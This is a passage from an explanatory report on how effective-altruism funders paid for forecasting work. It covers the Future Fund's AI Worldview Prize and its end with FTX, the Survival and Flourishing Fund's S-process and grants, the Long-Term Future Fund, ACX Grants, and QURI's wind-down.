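The fund's most ambitious forecasting project was a prize for changing its mind about AI. On September 23, 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose published arguments did so (*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, 2022). They suspected they were making at least one big mistake. AI might be "a misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more of the money, or the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. Finding out would change how they spent "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

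They imagined a world in which computer programs could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, and defined AGI as AI systems that would transform the world that profoundly, even if a few jobs still needed people. The starting probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he said he would be willing to bet on either side at those odds.

| Question | Beckstead's probability | Change needed for $500,000 | Change needed for $1.5 million |
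|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 1, 2043? | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 1, 2100? | 60% | Down to 30% | Not offered |

Beckstead imagined the yearly probability of AGI arriving as a gently falling line, about twice as high in 2022 as at the end of the century. If the total is 60% by 2100, such a line gives almost exactly 20% by 2043, so the two figures are consistent. It also gives about 41% by 2070. Multiplying that by 15% gives roughly a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe. This is twice the median AI expert's figure for extinction by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and about 16 times the median superforecaster's, though Beckstead's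 question also covered catastrophes that people survive.

Entrants who fell short of the thresholds could still win $200,000 for the best reference work or critique on one of the questions. The fund also promised at least six smaller prizes, worth $195,000 in all, unless larger ones replaced them.

Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit it was a mistake, so the fund arranged for Good Judgment Inc. to pick a panel of superforecasters. The panel would read some of the most popular entries and could award prizes that the fund had wrongly withheld. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that superforecasters had only proved themselves on shorter-term questions, and compared them to a jury of sensible laypeople. The panel was a useful check but a limited one, because it could guarantee only $200,000 to someone the fund had refused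 a $1.5 million prize.

A bigger problem is that the prizes rewarded persuasion. Forecasters earn a good Brier score by being right. Entrants only had to convince Beckstead and the people he trusted, and nobody could check their forecasts until 2043 or later. Large changes also paid much better than small ones. A careful essay showing that 20% was about right might have earned $200,000 at most. The fund's defence was fair, since only large changes would clearly affect its grants, but paying more for them gave entrants a reason to exaggerate.

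By 2026, 20% by 2043 looked low. If nobody had learned anything new about AI after September 2022, four years without AGI would have brought Beckstead's figure down to about 16%. What people did learn pointed the other way. AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, and by 2026, Rosenberg wrote, some of them were predicting transformative change within a few years. Anyone who thinks that more likely than not should also put AGI by 2043 above 50%, past the 45% that would have won $500,000. (Transformative change may not meet the fund's definition of AGI, so this is a loose comparison.)

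### The collapse and the successor contest

The prize was supposed to stay open until December 23. On November 10, with FTX collapsing, the whole team resigned in an open letter, citing possible "deception or dishonesty" at the company (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In the letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees and offered to answer questions as private individuals. Beckstead later added a note to the prize announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid and that entrants should save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

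Open Philanthropy (2023) ran that contest with $225,000 in prizes, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest prize. It accepted anything published since the day the Future Fund announced its own competition, so people who had already started writing could still enter. It kept two of the Future Fund's three questions and dropped the one about AGI by 2100.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't write for one person. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. These were also the Future Fund's two thresholds for a $500,000 prize, so the judges already disagreed by as much as the Future Fund had thought would significantly alter its plans. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

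This time the panel had no outside judges, and the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader one. Critics in the same discussion argued that like-minded people tend to reinforce each other's views, and that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally choose mostly outside experts as judges. Open Philanthropy replied that it had considered this, but that the prize was meant to change its own thinking, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether an essay had done so. That is a good reason to include employees on the panel but a weaker reason to include only employees, because an argument can be right and still fail to persuade the people it criticises.

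Open Philanthropy also mentioned that it was working with people who disagreed with it about AI risk to find out what would change each side's mind. The description fits FRI's 22-person study.

Six entries shared the $225,000. Two won $50,000 each, two won $37,500 each and two won $25,000 each. The judges did not agree with everything in the winning entries, and valued some mainly for explaining a view the judges didn't hold. According to the EA Forum's account of the contest, they thought a different panel might well have chosen other winners. Open Philanthropy also warned readers not to treat the winning topics as a guide to its future grants.

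### What grantees kept and lost

A person familiar with the matter told Financial Advisor that the Future Fund would never pay about $90 million it had promised. Grantees who had already received money could not be sure of keeping it. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, lawyers for the bankrupt company listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group and first tried to recover the larger ones.

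Metaculus promised to pay its tournament winners even if it had to return the grant. Manifold's position was more complicated because it had received both a $1 million investment, which gave Alameda shares in the company, and a separate $500,000 grant for charity markets. It had spent about $120,000 of the grant by the time it was planning its own grants program in 2023. Some of its FTX money stayed in an account while Manifold waited to learn what would happen to the money, according to *Future Fund*, a collection of passages from Scott Alexander's blog.

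How much the Swift Centre received from the Future Fund isn't public. The fund announced $2 million for it, and according to an EA Forum page, the centre "has received" that sum as of July 2022. But in the 2026 dispute over forecasting grants, a Swift Centre staff member denied that it had received millions. Most likely, the fund approved $2 million but collapsed before paying all of it, and the EA Forum page listed the announced sum as paid. The 2026 exchange didn't cover the Future Fund's award because Abramovitch had worked from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. The Future Fund's $5.9 million for forecasting is the amount it promised, some of which it never paid.

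Regranting continued on a smaller scale in 2023, when Manifund started a program with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, each with $50,000 to $400,000 to give away. This time the regrantors' names were public, and people could comment on most grants on Manifund's website. In 2026, Manifund listed people it would like as regrantors, including Zhang, Balwit (by then chief of staff at the AI company Anthropic), Aschenbrenner and Abramovitch. Manifund is also looking for more people from forecasting.

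## The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants

The Future Fund gave its regrantors separate budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also relies on outsiders, called recommenders, but uses software to combine their ratings into a single list of grants. Most of the money has come from Jaan Tallinn, who chooses the recommenders, decides how much money each one directs, and can change the final amounts.

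Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support. According to the fund, it started in 2019 with about $2 million of Tallinn's money, which came through a nonprofit Critch had co-founded. Critch has since described his role as a volunteer adviser, taking about two hours a week. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company whose chief executive is Ethan Ashkie, runs the software and daily operations.

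The company can decline to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 proposed grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). It had first told recommenders that this panel could veto grants, but later corrected that.

### How the S-process works

The S stands for "simulation". In the round of late 2021, the process went roughly like this:

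1. Tallinn picked the recommenders, partly at random, from a list of candidates with varied views.
2. The recommenders declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it.
3. For each applicant, each recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars the applicant could usefully spend, and the shape of the curve between them.
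4. The recommenders met several times to argue and revise their numbers. The software helped them find their largest disagreements.
5. Tallinn decided how much money each recommender would direct.
6. The software took turns on the recommenders' behalf, each time giving $1,000 to whichever project that recommender now valued most.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $100,000 each. The table below shows how they rate the first dollar given to each of three projects. Every $20,000 that a project receives, from either of them, lowers the value of its next dollar by one point until it reaches zero.

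| Project | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | S-process award | Award from averaging their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting platform | 10 | 0 | $100,000 | $92,000 |
| AI safety research | 7 | 8 | $70,000 | $96,000 |
| Policy group | 0 | 6 | $30,000 | $12,000 |

Ana spends everything on the platform. Her last dollar there is still worth 5 points to her, while another dollar for research would be worth only 3.5 because Ben has already put so much into it. Ben puts $40,000 into research, which lowers the value of another dollar there to 6 points, and splits his other $60,000 evenly between research and the policy group. Ben's view that the platform is worthless doesn't affect its award. The award depends heavily on how much money Tallinn trusts each of them to direct. If he let Ana direct only $50,000 and Ben $150,000, the platform would get half as much.

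An application that any one evaluator really likes will get funded even if the others dislike it, as Larks, a commenter on the EA Forum, pointed out. Since 2024 the fund has reduced this effect a little with a simulated recommender, which averages everyone's ratings and has directed about a tenth of the money.

The process favored applicants who asked for a lot. By default, the value assigned to each additional dollar fell linearly as an applicant received more, so for an applicant who could use $1 million, it was still half its initial level after the first $500,000. If an applicant could use only $100,000, more money would look almost worthless well before they had received the full amount. In late 2021, the fund also had more money than any one recommender wanted to spend, so applicants mostly had to convince someone that funding them was better than saving the money. An award from this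 fund is therefore fairly weak evidence that anyone there considered forecasting a priority.

The fund has since added an earlier stage. It says about 40 people called speculators have budgets totaling roughly $20 million for quick grants, and that applicants are guaranteed consideration by the recommenders only if they receive one of these grants.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's forecasting grants

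The round for the first half of 2022 was the best for general forecasting projects. Five recommenders took part, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) announced $461,000 for QURI, $346,000 for the Social Science Prediction Platform and $343,000 for Manifold. The three awards made up about 14% of the round's $8.1 million. The Social Science Prediction Platform, based at the University of Toronto, collects predictions of what social-science studies will find.

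A QURI researcher complained that the money generally arrived much later than expected, which made it less useful. Manifold, for instance, had already raised money from investors.

| Round | Forecasting awards, and awards to groups that study AI's future | Whole round |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | QURI $461,000; Social Science Prediction Platform $346,000; Manifold $343,000 | $8.1 million |
| Late 2022 | AI Impacts $546,000 | $10 million |
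| 2024 | AI Futures Project $505,000; Sentinel $131,000; Manifund $90,000; QURI $62,000 | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project $2,035,000; Metaculus $750,000; Sage $170,000 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project $1,305,000; Epoch AI $646,000; AI Impacts $351,000; Sage $298,000 | $63.6 million |

(The early 2022 total comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Some of the 2025 money depended on recipients raising matching donations.)

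The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) does not list QURI or Manifold, which had both received awards six months earlier. Three of that round's six recommenders, Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant, made their names public. A new panel may have had different preferences, or QURI and Manifold may not have applied.

Over the following years the money moved toward forecasts about AI. Almost half of the money in the table went to the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2025, forecasting received 8.6% of the recommended money if the AI Futures Project is counted as a forecasting group, and 2.7% if it isn't. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29 million of $34.3 million, and lists forecasting among the causes that shared what was left after AI and biosecurity.

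The fund lists nearly all of these awards as "general support" and publishes no reasons, so the awards don't show why the recommenders chose these groups. Tallinn's priorities guide the recommenders, but the recommenders are free to fund other things.

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder and supplied most of the money for Epoch AI and nearly all of it for Sage. So some of Moskovitz's money still reached forecasting groups in the year Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund. Metaculus, QURI, Manifold and FRI were not on the 2026 list.

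The recommenders often came from the same circles as the applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan, the head of Metaculus, among that year's twelve recommenders. Metaculus was not on the 2024 list of awards. It got its $750,000 in 2025, mostly from the main group of six recommenders. Four of the six were named, all of them new that year: Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

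The 2025 round also shows that applicants may lose little money under the conflict rules. A recommender with a conflict can't fund the applicant, but others who like the applicant can make up the difference. Bourgon and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records only $46,000 for MIRI from their group of recommenders, but $1,561,000 from a separate group of three.

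It isn't clear whether Critch was on QURI's board when it won $461,000. Ozzie Gooen of QURI has said that Critch has served on the board, but gave no dates. The conflict rules apply to recommenders. Advising the fund and designing its procedure need not involve choosing grantees, and there is no sign that Critch took part in the decision to fund QURI.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers published reasons for many of their grants. In the early years they worked from a shared spreadsheet, where each manager could vote on an application and suggest an amount.

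Oliver Habryka was responsible for the fund's three main forecasting grants of April 2019. Metaculus received $70,000 to expand its platform and community. Gooen, who started QURI that year, also received $70,000, to build forecasting software. Jacob Lagerros received $27,000 for a service that would let researchers on existential risk easily put questions to skilled forecasters. The Lagerros grant had the most direct link to AI, because the intended users included AI safety and policy researchers. The other two supported general tools that such researchers might use.

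By 2021 Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, and Habryka was still a manager. The fund depended heavily on other funders. The report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, where Bergal worked, provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Habryka also helped Critch design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants and served as a recommender there in late 2021. Because of these overlaps, a forecasting project that won money from several of these funders had not necessarily convinced several independent groups.

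In February 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Manifold's three founders $200,000 for four months' work, equivalent to about $200,000 a year each. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes Linchuan Zhang's notes on the decision, his first substantial grant investigation. Zhang wanted three strong engineers to work on projects connected with effective altruism, and thought the movement lacked software teams that worked well together. Manifold's speed also impressed him. He wrote that the case for the founders was enough to justify the grant, which was not, at the time, a bet on play-money prediction markets.

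Zhang also later led the Future Fund's $1 million investment in Manifold. By June 2023 he was less sure about the first grant, because the collapse of FTX had made $200,000 much harder to replace. He was still glad that Manifold existed, mainly because he thought it helped people practise careful reasoning.

Zhang also recommended $71,000 for Solomon Sia to study how American regulators could accommodate prediction markets while protecting their users. Zhang described himself as more cynical about these markets than most effective altruists interested in forecasting, but thought they could uncover information and make it common knowledge. His main argument did not depend on AI risk in either case. He mentioned AI in the notes on Sia only to suggest that growing worry about it might make people with unusual skills easier to recruit by 2023.

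### Why the fund closed, and what replaced it

The fund's managers decided in 2026 to stop running it, for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. Since 2017, other funders had set up programs for much of the same AI safety work. Most of the managers also had other jobs by design, so that the people judging the work also did that kind of work, and several now thought those jobs were a better use of their time.

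The closure also had a legal reason. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many of the grants its managers liked best went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics. These grants took a lot of staff time and exposed the centre to legal and reputational risk. The manager who announced the closure had begun avoiding some grants for that reason. He or she thought the centre was right to be careful but didn't want to keep working that way.

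The managers chose not to pass the name to a new team, because the fund's record mainly reflected their own judgment. They split its remaining money between two successors:

- **The Transformative AI Fund**, under Lowe Lundin, will get about a quarter. It takes applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals and new projects that reduce risks from powerful AI.
- **Lightcone Commons**, which Habryka started, will distribute most of the rest under the old managers' direction. It uses a version of the S-process in which evaluators rank projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

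Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15–25 million in its first round, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders, and then to hold a round about every three months. It also took over nearly all of the old fund's pending applications, with the applicants' consent.

Forecasting projects can apply to either successor, but the Transformative AI Fund has a narrower scope than the old fund. Sia's work on market regulation, for example, would need a clearer connection to AI.

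### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He chooses the winners with help from outside evaluators and funds the grants with his own money and contributions from readers. The first round, in late 2021, drew 656 applications. In the blog post *ACX Grants Results*, Alexander explained that he rejected some because he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them, and others because a reviewer feared that success would help the wrong people, including researchers making AI more capable.

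AI risk was thus a reason to turn some projects down, but it isn't clear that it was ever Alexander's reason for making a forecasting grant. His best-known forecasting grant was $20,000 for what became Manifold. Its founders, Grugett, Grugett and Chen, mentioned the award in a later funding proposal, along with $2,000 from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

Manifold first won $20,000 from Alexander. By the summer of 2022, it had also won $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, $343,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.5 million from the Future Fund, for a total of about $2.1 million from four of the five funders. Zhang had a large part in two of the four decisions.

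In 2023, Alexander and Manifold used forecasting projects to test an impact market, a different way of giving grants. Investors pay for a project at the start, and a charity that likes the results buys the credit from them afterward. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a collection of passages from Alexander's blog, gives an example in which two people invest $25,000 each in a campaign for an animal welfare law. The law passes, and an animal rights charity that would have been willing to spend $75,000 on it pays them that amount, so each makes a 50% profit. The investors take the risk of guessing which campaigns will succeed, so the charity doesn't have to.

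For the test, Alexander and Manifold promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects, and investors backed 18, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. Six months later, five judges including Alexander decided what each was worth. Some had collapsed, and their investors lost everything, while others had done far better than the investors expected. One of the organisers, writing on Astral Codex Ten, rated the round about 6 out of 10 and wanted to open trading to people who weren't accredited investors, evaluate projects more often and give grantees more support. Because the guaranteed money came to about $1,100 per project, the test gave little evidence of whether investors would take this risk on larger projects.

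The later rounds covered many subjects. In 2024, Alexander chose some winners directly and invited the other applicants to try an impact market, according to Manifund. He also passed on several AI alignment applications because he couldn't fully evaluate them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024).

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists a $5,000 grant to Charlie Molthrop to make prediction markets easier for ordinary people to use. Molthrop had already built a bot that posts sudden changes on important Manifold markets. The same round paid for computing time to write thousands of book-length stories about AI behaving well, in the hope that future models would train on them. Scott Alexander gave AI behaviour as the purpose of the stories, but described Molthrop's grant only in terms of better interfaces.

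### QURI, from its first grants to maintenance mode

QURI received money from most of the funders covered here. Gooen received $70,000 in 2019, and QURI later received $461,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2022, $200,000 from the Future Fund for Squiggle, and another $62,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and several individual donors also gave. The staff was always small. Its main full-time members were Gooen, a researcher and a software engineer, and for the last year it was mostly just Gooen.

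In November 2026 Gooen announced that QURI was going into maintenance mode. It will keep Squiggle's website running, along with Guesstimate, an older tool for estimates with ranges. It will not write new software or do new research. It is also shutting down Foretold, its early forecasting platform, and Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts, neither of which had worked for some time.

Gooen found fundraising difficult, even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year. Most funders connected with effective altruism now focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biosecurity. Gooen recalled that the Future Fund and then Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had taken an interest in work like QURI's, but both closed fairly quickly.

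Money was only part of the explanation. QURI still has enough to maintain its software for at least four years, but Gooen wanted more computing power than it could afford. He had also become more worried that powerful AI might arrive soon, and he had an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. After a lot of thought, he decided that the job would do more good.

Selling the software would probably not have solved the problem. Gooen thought the market was small and that a company would have to change direction to grow. He was also more interested in helping altruistic researchers than in winning business customers. Language models were also making it less clear what a large company would gain from a tool like Squiggle.
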